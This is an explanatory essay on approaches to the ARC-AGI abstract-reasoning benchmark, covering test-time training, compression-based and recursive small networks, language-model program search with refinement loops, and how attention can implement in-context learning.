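Scores rose sharply in the 2026 competition. On 4 December the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the threshold it had set for the competition. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Faisal adds that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. But he credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe almost any method people have tried on ARC. This does not establish that the winners trained on each task's examples, so it would be wrong to count 91.25% as a result for test-time training.

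Nguyen and Trinh's entries give some reason to doubt that weight updates drove the jump. They worked within the competition's limits, and their best version of NVARC averaged 33.06% on the semi-private tasks over five runs. They also ran two newer reasoning models whose weights stayed fixed during the test. Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.03%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 56.67% with a tool for checking programs. Both models are far larger than NVARC's, with 27 billion and (before pruning) 125 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training, which might have improved the larger models too. But it does show that by late 2026 an entrant could beat a well-tuned version of the previous year's winner without updating weights during the test.

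In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) paired NVARC with a program-searching solver that has no neural network. Their solver needs about 30 seconds of CPU time per task and finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, so it took little time away from NVARC. Together the two scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which is two or three points above NVARC's usual score alone but still far below the winners.

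### Why training on a few examples helps

Why test-time training works is not obvious, because the demonstrations are already in the model's context window and rotated copies of them add no new observations. Part of the explanation is feedback. Test-time training hides an answer, measures how far off the model's prediction was and corrects the weights, whereas merely reading the demonstrations doesn't test whether the model would have predicted them correctly. Test-time training also gives the model many more steps of computation on the puzzle than a single reading does.

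In *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), Jonas Hübotter and colleagues argue that test-time training can help even with familiar material, whereas earlier explanations held that it helps when a task lies outside the training data. Their reason is that today's models are still too small for everything they have to represent. A model that covers a huge range of concepts has to share its weights among them, so it represents each one imperfectly. Any single task involves only a few of those concepts. A brief round of training can devote the model's capacity to them, and it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else while the task lasts. The theory assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in its internal space and that each input involves a small number of them. Under those assumptions, Hübotter and colleagues show that a model specialised to the test case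 can make substantially smaller errors than one trained for all cases at once.

If this is right, small models should gain the most, since they have the least capacity. The results of Akyürek and colleagues fit reasonably well. Their larger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards the versions with one billion and three billion parameters scored the same. With one adapter shared across puzzles, the model solved seven fewer tasks, which also fits, because a shared adapter cannot specialise in any one puzzle. The BIG-Bench Hard results fit less well, since a shared adapter did better there than separate ones. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. ARC puzzles all look alike to the model but follow different rules, so training on one can interfere with another. The verbal tasks are easy to tell apart, and some teach related skills, such as ordering three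 objects and ordering five. Specialising in a family of related tasks may therefore be better than specialising in one, at least when each task has only ten examples.

It is also hard to predict from the theory which tasks will benefit. On BIG-Bench Hard, 12 of the 27 tasks improved by at least two points and two got worse by at least that much. Matching brackets and putting adjectives in their natural order were among the tasks that improved most. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions such as "not (true and false)" fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method suits tasks with a regular pattern the model can learn, and helps little with tasks that require step-by-step calculation. They call the question open, and a handful of tasks is not enough evidence to settle it.

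### Where the method breaks down

The most basic limit is the number of examples. The 240 practice tasks in the example above all come from three demonstration pairs. If two different rules fit all three pairs, they also fit every rotated and recoloured copy, so training on the copies cannot show which rule the puzzle's author intended. Puzzles with only two pairs are harder still, because holding one out leaves the model to guess the rule from a single example.

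The transformations do affect that guess. Suppose the demonstrations fit both "the shape on the left changes" and "the shape with the most cells changes". In a mirrored copy, the first rule becomes "the shape on the right changes", while the second stays the same. A single adapter trains on all the copies, so it will probably favour the rule that holds in every one. This bias suits ARC, where many rules don't depend on direction, and it may partly explain why the transformations help so much. But the developers introduced this bias, and it will mislead the model when the rule does depend on left and right. Most real problems also have no equivalent of rotating a grid. To use the method on medical records, for example, a developer would have to know which changes to a record preserve its meaning.

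Computing time is another constraint, and each task adds to it. The competition allows 12 hours on four modest graphics processors for 240 tasks, or 720 processor-seconds per task. NVARC's training alone takes between 193 and 870 seconds per task, and the whole procedure takes between 517 and 1,371. Entrants have little room to reduce the computation. When Nguyen and Trinh halved the number of training copies and answer versions and limited each task to 720 seconds, the score fell to 12.5%, partly because the run left some inputs unanswered.

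More training can hurt as well. NVARC makes one pass over its 128 copies. With 160 copies, two passes and a slightly lower search cut-off, the score dropped from about 29% to 20%. Training too gently also lowered the score, to 25.69% when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was a fifth of its usual value. Each of these results came from a single run, and repeated runs of the same configuration typically differ by about two points, so only the larger drops are beyond doubt. When a system has only three examples to learn from, nothing during training shows that it has learned too much from them, so someone has to find the right settings beforehand on other puzzles.

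The method also depends heavily on what the model learned earlier. Using the same test-time procedure, Akyürek and colleagues scored 47.1% with their own fine-tuned model and 53.0% with BARC's, so the different preparation added about six points. Nguyen and Trinh raised the mean score of NVARC's model from 28.96% to 31.72% by fine-tuning it on 1,920 more real ARC task records before the test. Competitors put great effort into this preparation. For one entry, described in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers generated more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks to train a model of only about 200 million parameters. Training on each puzzle also matters, since the same prepared models did much worse on ARC when Akyürek and colleagues left it out.

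## Learning a task with no pre-training at all

Most test-time training systems start with a network already trained on many puzzles, so their scores reflect both what the network learned beforehand and what it learned from the puzzle being solved. One way to separate the two is to remove the pre-training. If a network starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, its success must come from adaptation or from knowledge its designers built into its structure.

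Several small systems come close to learning a task with no pre-training. Chollet and colleagues count CompressARC, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model as "zero-pretraining" methods. The label fits CompressARC much better than the other two, which train on hundreds of ARC tasks at once.

### The shortest description of a puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, based CompressARC on the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest complete description of the data. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) writes the length as a sum:

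L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the rule, and L(D | M) is the length of the information that must be added to the rule to reproduce the data exactly. A very simple rule needs a lot of added information, while a rule that lists every exception is itself long.

An invented puzzle might have three demonstration pairs of 10-by-10 grids, in which each output is the mirror image of its input. A cell with ten possible colours takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so writing out the three outputs cell by cell takes about 1,000 bits. The rule "flip each input left to right" might take 50 bits, and it reproduces all three outputs without corrections and also gives an answer for the test input. The rule "flip every input except the test input, which turns black" fits the known grids equally well but takes more bits, so the principle favours the first rule.

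The same thing happens on real ARC tasks. In one example from *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), finding the right rule raised L(M) from 17.9 to 127.4 but cut L(D | M) from 12,359.0 to 1,711.3. The remaining 1,711.3 was all for describing the input grids, since the rule fully explained the outputs.

These lengths depend on the language used to write the rules. "Flip" is short only if the language has a word for it. Designers can therefore build in knowledge by choosing the language, and Liao and Gu built in a lot this way.

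### How CompressARC works

Nobody can search through every possible program for the shortest one, so CompressARC approximates the search with gradient descent on a neural network of 76,000 weights. Most ARC networks take an input grid and predict the output. This one takes a set of random numbers, z, and generates the whole puzzle from them, including the missing output. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution that z comes from, to reduce this loss:

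loss = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(generated grids, known grids)

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how much information about the puzzle z contains, by comparing the learned distribution of z with plain random noise. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 for a number left as plain noise (μ = 0, σ = 1) and about 6.3 nats, or 9.1 bits, for a number held close to 3 (μ = 3, σ = 0.1).

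The second term is the amount of information needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. It doesn't include the missing output, so the network can fill that in any way. But reusing the rule that generates the other outputs usually takes the least information, and this is how the network arrives at an answer.

The loss doesn't include the length of the weights, but the network's structure makes it difficult to lower the loss by storing the puzzle in them. By default, the network treats all colours alike, and likewise all orientations and all orders of the demonstration pairs. If red plays a special part in a puzzle, that information has to come from z, where it adds to the loss.

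Liao and Gu tracked the network's training on a puzzle in which light blue lines divide the grid into boxes. In the output, the corner boxes are black, the middle box is magenta, and each side box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps the network reproduced the blue lines. By step 200 it was producing patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 the side boxes had the right colours. After training, 14 of the 18 tables of numbers that make up z held no information. The other four recorded where the lines ran and which colour went with which direction, much as a person might describe the rule. In some repeat runs, a necessary table lost its information early in training, and the network then usually failed to find the answer.

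CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes, per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs alone, and it solved only three of the 400 evaluation puzzles (0.75%). Training on a single puzzle therefore achieves very little with the wrong network or loss, but the two methods differed in both, so this comparison can't show which mattered more.

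CompressARC's network also contains layers designed for grids, such as one that shifts a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu used the ARC training puzzles to design these layers but never trained the network on those puzzles. The layers determine what the system can do. For example, it can extend a pattern a short way across the grid, but not a long way. So people supplied much of the relevant knowledge, even though the network learned each puzzle's rule from that puzzle alone. A system can have plenty of built-in knowledge without any training data. Liao and Gu's comparison table, for example, includes a brute-force search over rules that scored 40% on the private tasks with no training.

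### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, describes a network called HRM with 27 million parameters in two modules. One module updates quickly and works on details, while the other updates more slowly and plans, an arrangement the researchers based on the brain. After each round of updates, the model has a predicted grid, which it can refine in another round, up to 16 in total. After training on roughly 1,000 tasks, HRM scored about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

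The paper credits the hierarchy for these results. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported a set of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. HRM itself scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ablations used the public tasks, where the full system scored 41%:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in place of the two modules, came within about five points of HRM.
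- Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one burst to eight doubled the score.
- Training on 300 altered copies of each task worked nearly as well as training on 1,000.
- Training on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the other 560, still gave 31%.

The refinement mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 bursts gained more than 15 points even when it could use only one burst to answer. This weakens the idea that HRM succeeds by thinking longer about each puzzle.

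Understanding the result for the 400 evaluation tasks requires knowing how HRM receives a puzzle. When it answers, it receives the test input and an identifier for the task and its transformation, but not the demonstration pairs. It must already have learned which rule goes with that identifier, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. Its developers trained it on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, though not on the hidden answers. ARC's rules allow this, but it means HRM's main training is a form of test-time training.

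ARC Prize concludes that learning from other tasks has limited benefits for HRM and that most of the score comes from learning the specific tasks in the test. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a network trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together can learn a lot from some that helps it with others. ARC Prize acknowledges the problem and guesses that training on each task separately would lower the score to about CompressARC's level, but it didn't try this.

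### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept HRM's repeated refinement and dropped the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network with seven million parameters. It works with the question x, its current answer y, and a latent state z, a set of numbers that serves as working memory and doesn't correspond to any grid. (This z is unrelated to the one in CompressARC.) Each improvement step goes as follows:

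1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and the new z.
3. It carries out this sequence three times in all.

One step therefore uses the network 21 times, and the maximum of 16 steps uses it 336 times. During training, the software compares y with the correct grid after every step, adjusts the weights and passes y and z on to the next step, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has. Keeping y and z separate helps because otherwise one set of numbers has to hold both the answer and the reasoning behind it. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, merging them reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%.

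TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. A network of 27 million parameters that predicted the answer directly scored 21.0% and zero. On the Sudoku puzzles, TRM did worse with four layers than with two when the four-layer version used fewer repetitions to keep the computation about equal. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network overfits such a small dataset, but says there is no theory to back this up.

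The figure of seven million parameters leaves out much of what TRM learns. Like HRM, it has an embedding, or list of learned numbers, for every altered version of every task. With 960 tasks, up to 1,000 versions of each and 512 numbers per embedding, that could come to about 490 million numbers. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, the developer mvakde puts TRM's total at more than 300 million parameters. TRM uses only one embedding at a time, so the network that does the computing is tiny. But the embeddings can store what distinguishes one puzzle's rule from another's, so they should count when comparing TRM's size with that of other models.

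### The same score without recursion

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (mvakde, 2026) describes a plain eight-layer transformer that matched TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, while TRM needed about three days on four data-centre processors. The 67 cents covers both training and answering.

This model has two important features. First, it gives each cell a three-dimensional position (its row, its column and whether it belongs to the input or the output grid), so matching cells in the two grids line up. Second, all of a task's pairs and their altered copies share a single task embedding. Without either feature, the score fell to 24%. TRM's repeated refinement is therefore not the only way to reach about 44%.

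Another of mvakde's ablations is the most useful result for separating adaptation from preparation. Training the transformer on each task separately, as CompressARC does, reduced its score from 44% to 20%. ARC Prize had guessed that HRM would score about the same if it were trained this way. The settings may have suited joint training better, which would exaggerate the drop. Still, the result suggests that more than half of the transformer's score comes from training on other puzzles, and that ARC Prize probably underestimated how much such systems learn across tasks.

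### What each system had to start with

None of these systems learned from text or photographs, but they differ in how much they learned from other puzzles.

| System | Other ARC-like tasks in training | Altered copies | Assumptions about grids built into the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | None | Many, including symmetry and special layers | 20% | 4% |
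| HRM | About 960 | Up to 1,000 per task | Few | 40% (32% semi-private) | 5% (2% semi-private) |
| TRM | About 960 for ARC-AGI-1 | 1,000 per task | Few | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| mvakde's transformer | About 1,000 | Yes, but fewer | Three-dimensional positions | 44% | 7% |
| 76-million-parameter entry | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | – | 35.69% (semi-private) |

CompressARC is the only system in the table whose headline score comes from learning each puzzle in isolation. Its 20% is good evidence that a network can work out some unfamiliar rules from a few examples without having practised on other puzzles. mvakde's transformer also scored 20% when trained one task at a time, which supports this because it has far fewer specialised parts. However, it trains on altered copies of each puzzle, which teach it some of the same symmetries that Liao and Gu built into CompressARC, so both systems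 had human help in understanding grids.

The scores for HRM, TRM and the jointly trained transformer show that about 1,000 small puzzles can replace internet-scale pre-training for a good part of ARC-AGI-1. These networks still rely on prior learning, since they have practised on hundreds of other puzzles by the time they answer one.

Test-time adaptation can account for most of a model's score even after its main training. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a network of 50 million parameters solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks after its main training, and 47.75% with test-time training. The weight updates did not produce the whole gain, because the second figure also benefits from two attempts, chosen from 128 candidate answers.

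The highest ARC-AGI-2 score in the table is also the hardest to interpret. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. Despite its name, that leaderboard used the semi-private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Nguyen and Trinh measured a lower average, about 29%, on the same set for NVARC, whose pre-trained model is about 50 times larger. Entrants can submit repeatedly and keep their best result, which makes the smaller model look slightly better than it is.

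Faisal doesn't say what the model trained on. "From scratch" means only that its weights began at random, so it may have trained on millions of synthetic puzzles, as the 200-million-parameter model in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* did. If so, its score would show how well a small, specialised model can do with enough training, but would be weak evidence about learning without preparation. The other systems in the table, which trained on about 1,000 tasks or fewer, all scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2.

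## Searching for a program that fits the examples

A network that trains on a puzzle stores the rule it learns in its weights, where nobody can read it. A solver can instead write the rule as a program, which people can read and a computer can execute exactly. Program synthesis is the automatic search for such a program.

### Propose, test and repair

Most solvers of this kind propose candidate programs, run each one on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs. They keep the candidates that come closest, repair them and test them again. Once a program reproduces every demonstration output, the solver runs it on the test input and submits the result.

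In the coloured-corner puzzle, where one of two blue shapes takes the colour of the corner cell, an early candidate might recolour the longer shape. This fits the first two demonstrations but fails on the third, where the square block changes colour. The solver keeps this candidate because it finds the shapes and reads the corner colour correctly, and only its choice of shape is wrong. Replacing length with the number of cells gives a program that passes all three demonstrations. On the test input, this program recolours the block of six cells and leaves the line of five unchanged.

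A program that recolours the shape with the largest bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains the shape) also passes. Every shape in the demonstrations and the test input fills its box, so the box's area equals the number of cells in the shape and the two programs agree. But if the test input had a five-cell L-shape, three cells tall and three wide, in place of the line, the L's box would cover nine cells and the block's only six. The bounding-box program would then recolour the L, while the other would recolour the block. The demonstrations don't determine which is right. A solver could prefer the shorter program, take a vote among all the programs that pass, or use ARC's two attempts to submit both answers.

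Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, found that about 9% of the programs that fit every demonstration gave the wrong output on the test. Roughly half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the passing programs were right, so a majority vote would have removed them.

### From brute force to language models

Finding a program that fits the examples is the harder problem. Early ARC solvers tried combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and filling. Johan Wind won the 2020 competition this way with a score of 20%. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, so fairly crude methods could solve nearly half of them.

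Wind's program scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks, but Li and colleagues point out that Wind had looked at those tasks while designing the program. Hand-written operations tend to suit the puzzles their author has seen.

Brute-force search also runs into combinatorial explosion. With 100 operations, there are 100 one-step programs, 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs. A computer testing 10,000 programs a second would finish the four-step programs in under three hours, but the five-step programs would take more than 11 days. Adding operations makes more puzzles solvable in principle but lengthens every search.

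A language model can avoid most of this work by proposing only programs that look plausible for the puzzle. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 2,048 Python programs for each task and used the demonstrations to choose among them. According to ARC Prize, this method scored 43%, and 42% on the public evaluation tasks. GPT-4o had scored below 10% when it answered directly, so the search added more than 30 points without changing the model's weights.

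Some of that gain came from human effort. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) describes spending about six days writing worked examples for the prompt, finding better ways to represent grids as text, and testing changes on the training tasks. The 50% in the title is the score on public tasks, using around 8,000 programs per task.

More samples helped, but large gains required far more of them. Chollet and colleagues estimate that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, roughly 49,000 times as many as it used to reach 43%. Each doubling would add about 2.7 percentage points. The estimate extends a trend far beyond the data, and the gains would stop early if GPT-4o could never write the right program for some puzzles. ARC Prize argues that accuracy can keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as the search has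 a verifier that contains the answer. ARC's demonstrations are a weaker verifier, since a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

### Refinement loops

Sampling millions of programs is wasteful if each one starts from scratch. A failed program often contains most of the solution, and the cells it gets wrong can show what needs fixing. In a refinement loop, the solver uses this feedback to improve its candidates over several rounds. Chollet and colleagues called such loops the central theme of 2025. They also count test-time training as a refinement loop, in which the "program" being refined is the network's weights.

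Jeremy Berman's solvers borrow from evolution. A 2024 version, which wrote Python, scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. For its successor, Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, switched from Python to plain English instructions and used xAI's Grok 4. The loop has three stages:

1. The model writes 30 candidate instructions.
2. If none of them solves every demonstration, the model revises each of the best five separately.
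3. If there is still no perfect candidate, the model sees the best five together and writes five new ones that can combine their ideas.

The solver therefore tries at most 40 instructions per task, about a fiftieth of Greenblatt's 2,048. The loop isn't the only reason for the reduction, because Grok 4 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o. A drawback of using English is that a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make a mistake even when the rule is correct, whereas a computer runs Python exactly.

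Eric Pang's solver uses a similar loop with Python and builds a library of useful pieces of code as it goes. If it writes a function that finds the largest object in a grid, it can reuse that function in later puzzles.

SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, improves the model that writes the programs. It fine-tunes a language model on the record of its own searches, so that the next search starts with better proposals. Even failed programs can serve as training data. A program that gives the wrong output for a puzzle is still a correct solution to some other puzzle, namely the one with the same inputs and the outputs the program actually produced. ARC Prize credits SOAR with up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1, using open models and no human-written solutions. (The foundation's technical report has performance improving "by up to 52%", which is a different claim and probably a slip.)

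Refinement also works with a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain. Poetiq built a harness around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. Chollet and colleagues report that the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. Each correct answer therefore cost about $2.60 without the harness and $57 with it. Poetiq said the same method brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score at about $60 per task.

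Poetiq's result shows that Gemini 3 Pro was considerably more capable than a single answer revealed. It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning from mistakes. The harness cost 38 times as much, so a fair test would spend the same amount on independent attempts and pick the best. Chollet and colleagues add that this kind of refinement requires a task that provides a feedback signal and an underlying model that already has enough knowledge of the domain. They also describe the harnesses they had seen so far as specific to one domain.

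### Why programs and direct predictions solve different puzzles

All these program searches use induction, which means finding an explicit rule and then applying it. Most networks with test-time training instead use transduction, predicting the output directly. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman's transduction solvers began to score well on ARC in late 2023, and researchers soon noticed that the two approaches solved different tasks.

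Li and colleagues tested whether this difference was real or a side effect of using different models and data. They started both solvers from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand, later 160, that each solved an ARC training task and generated new inputs for it. They then used OpenAI's models to recombine these programs into hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, and trained one copy of Llama to write the program behind a puzzle and the other to produce the output grid.

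Induction lets the solver check its work, so the combined system tried it first and used the transduction model's answer only when no program fitted the demonstrations.

| Training puzzles | Induction | Transduction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| 200,000 | 30.50% | 19.25% | 37.50% |
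| 400,000, with test-time training for transduction | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |

These scores are for the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. In the smaller experiments, one solver failed most of the puzzles that the other got right. Li and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and found the same split, which rules out luck as the main explanation.

On ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks sorted by concept, induction did better at counting, and transduction did better at judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. This split makes sense because counting takes only a line or two of code and gives an exact result for any number of objects. The general direction of an irregular shape is easy for a network to judge but awkward to define in code. Programs are also good at chaining several exact steps together.

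The difference may shrink as solvers improve. In the first row of the table, the separate scores add up to 24.57%, 5.07 points more than the combined score, so the two solvers overlapped on at most about a quarter of the puzzles that the pair solved. In the last row, the same calculation gives an overlap of up to 43%. Some increase is inevitable when both scores rise, and the last experiment gave the transduction model 100,000 extra examples. But Li and colleagues say that, in theory, the two models should converge with unlimited training data. The split seems to reflect what is easy to learn from a limited number of examples, rather than a fixed boundary between two kinds of problem.

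Program search also depends more on computation. The 38% score took 20,000 programs per task. When Li and colleagues cut the number of programs to a few hundred to meet the competition's limits, induction scored 4% on the private tasks, while a reduced version of the transduction model scored 18%.

Both solvers differed from people in which puzzles were difficult for them. They were more accurate than people on the fifth of the tasks that people found hardest, but less accurate on the fifth that people found easiest. Apparently, some puzzles are simple to express as code but hard for people to see, while others rely on human intuitions that the solvers didn't learn from the synthetic puzzles.

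### Program search without a neural network

AlexNot is a solver that searches for programs without using a neural network. Case and Danger based it on the same minimum description length principle as CompressARC, but it searches through readable programs instead of adjusting weights. It evolves a population of candidate programs, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement and counting. It also keeps many possible answers and estimates how likely each one is.

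AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for $0.000035 per task, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of 2025 on the private tasks, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot, since developers can study public tasks but cannot see private ones. Even so, the result is surprising because ARC-AGI-2's designers had removed puzzles that brute force could solve. AlexNot's advantage over older searches must come largely from the compression score and pattern-matchers that people supplied.

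Pairing AlexNot with NVARC added only two or three points to NVARC's usual score, but the gain fits the finding that symbolic and neural solvers succeed on different puzzles. Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to a task without coloured grids, recovering known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements.

### Searching a language that the network learns

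Li and colleagues concluded that combining two separate solvers would not be enough, and suggested writing programs in a language whose basic operations are neural. Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane's related latent program network puts the whole program in neural form. An encoder turns the demonstration pairs into a list of numbers that represents the rule, and a decoder uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. At test time, gradient descent adjusts the list until the decoder reproduces the demonstrations, while the network's weights stay fixed.

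Because the rule is a small list of numbers, the search has little room to overfit. But the network struggles to build a new rule out of familiar parts, since it represents every rule as a single point and applies it in one pass. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, replaced the single point with a sequence of symbols. Their system, the Neural Language Interpreter, works as follows:

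1. During training, the network invents its own vocabulary of operations. A penalty on using many different symbols encourages it to reuse the same ones.
2. Given a new task, an encoder makes a first guess at the sequence of operations. A "skip" symbol lets it write programs of different lengths.
3. An interpreter applies the symbols one at a time, with each step working on the result of the last.
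4. Gradient descent improves the sequence. To make this possible, each position holds a blend of symbols at first, and the blend gradually sharpens towards a single one.

Macfarlane and colleagues trained several systems to shift sequences of 20 items by one to five places, then tested them on shifts of six to ten. A shift of eight is easy for a system that can combine a shift of five with a shift of three. In-context learning and test-time training both scored 0%, and a latent program network with gradient search scored 3%. The new system scored 0% with its first guess and 10% when it sampled alternative programs. It got strong results only with gradient search, so it needed a good way to search for programs as well as a language that could express the answer.

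These are toy problems, and the baselines were networks trained for the experiment, so their zero scores don't show what large language models can do. The system also did well on DeepCoder, a standard test of programs that manipulate lists, against competitors that had learned from the correct programs as well as from examples. The evaluation did not include ARC puzzles, and nobody yet knows whether a learned language of this kind can handle their variety.

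### Chollet's proposed design

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet proposes a system that combines neural guidance with exact search and accumulates its own building blocks. The Decoder describes the same design as a "programmer-like meta-learner". The design uses neural networks for pattern recognition and program search for rule-based reasoning.

The system would have a library of reusable functions, some of them ordinary code and others small neural networks. When a new task arrives, a neural network trained on many earlier searches suggests which functions are likely to be useful and how they might fit together. A discrete search then assembles them into programs and tests the programs on the examples. If the system writes much the same subroutine for several tasks, it generalizes the subroutine and adds it to the library. Every copy of the system would share one library,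 so each problem would need solving only once.

The system needs both the library, which makes programs shorter, and the network, which keeps the search from slowing down as the library grows. Suppose a task needs a program of four operations, each chosen from 100. There are 100 million possible programs. If earlier tasks have added the first two operations to the library as one block and the last two as another, the system needs only two blocks out of 102, which gives 10,404 combinations. But once the library grows to 10,000 blocks, there are again 100 million two-block programs. If the network can narrow the choice to ten plausible blocks at each step, only 100 programs remain.

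A network can guide the search only if good programs resemble one another enough for it to learn where to look. Chollet thinks the evidence so far suggests they do, and the success of language models at writing code strongly supports his view. Greenblatt's and Berman's solvers already use a network to propose programs and then test them, and Pang's adds a growing library. This success also weakens the case for a completely new kind of system, because ordinary language models provide the guidance. However, these models learned to program from an enormous amount of code, and Chollet wants a system that learns as efficiently as a person, from as little experience.

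Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the research lab Ndea to build the system. When Chollet announced the lab in January 2025, he spoke of a "small but real chance" of creating AI that learns as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, lists a staff of 15.

Ndea has published little about its progress. In April 2026, it said it was building "a new branch of machine learning" as an alternative to deep learning, based on what it calls Symbolic Descent. The name suggests a method that improves programs step by step, as gradient descent improves weights, but Ndea appears to have published no technical description or test score by late 2026. Its most detailed public work is the paper on the Neural Language Interpreter, which Bonnet co-wrote as a member of Ndea. The paper covers one part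 of Chollet's design, a learned vocabulary with a guided search, but not the library that grows from task to task.

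## Reasoning and in-context learning: adapting without changing weights

A language model with frozen weights can learn about a new puzzle only from the text in its context window. Experiments on small networks show in some detail how this learning works.

### How a frozen layer can learn from examples

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from layers of a mechanism called attention. The network holds each token as a list of numbers, and an attention layer updates each list by adding information from other tokens' lists. The layer computes a "query" for the token it is updating, and a "key" and a "value" for every token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the layer adds. The weights that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed, but the matches depend on the input, so the same layer can process two inputs quite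 differently.

This is enough for a simple kind of learning, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed for linear regression. The task is to find the table of numbers W in the rule y = Wx from N examples, each an input xᵢ with its output yᵢ. The usual loss is the average squared error:

L(W) = (1 ÷ 2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by:

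ΔW = −(η ÷ N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after that step is:

prediction = (η ÷ N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer can compute the last line directly. The new input x serves as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value, so the layer multiplies each known output by how well its input matches the new one and adds up the results. It differs from a standard layer only in leaving out the softmax, a function that turns the matches into proportions. The layer makes the same prediction as a model trained for one step on the examples, without changing any weights.

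Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), and the new input is 3. The matches are 3, 6 and −3. Multiplying each match by its example's output gives 6, 24 and 6, which add up to 36. With η = 0.5, the layer multiplies this by 0.5 ÷ 3 and predicts 6, which is correct because the examples happen to suit this η. With examples at x = 1, 1 and −1, the same layer predicts 3, because one step covers only half the distance to the right rule, though more layers can take more steps.

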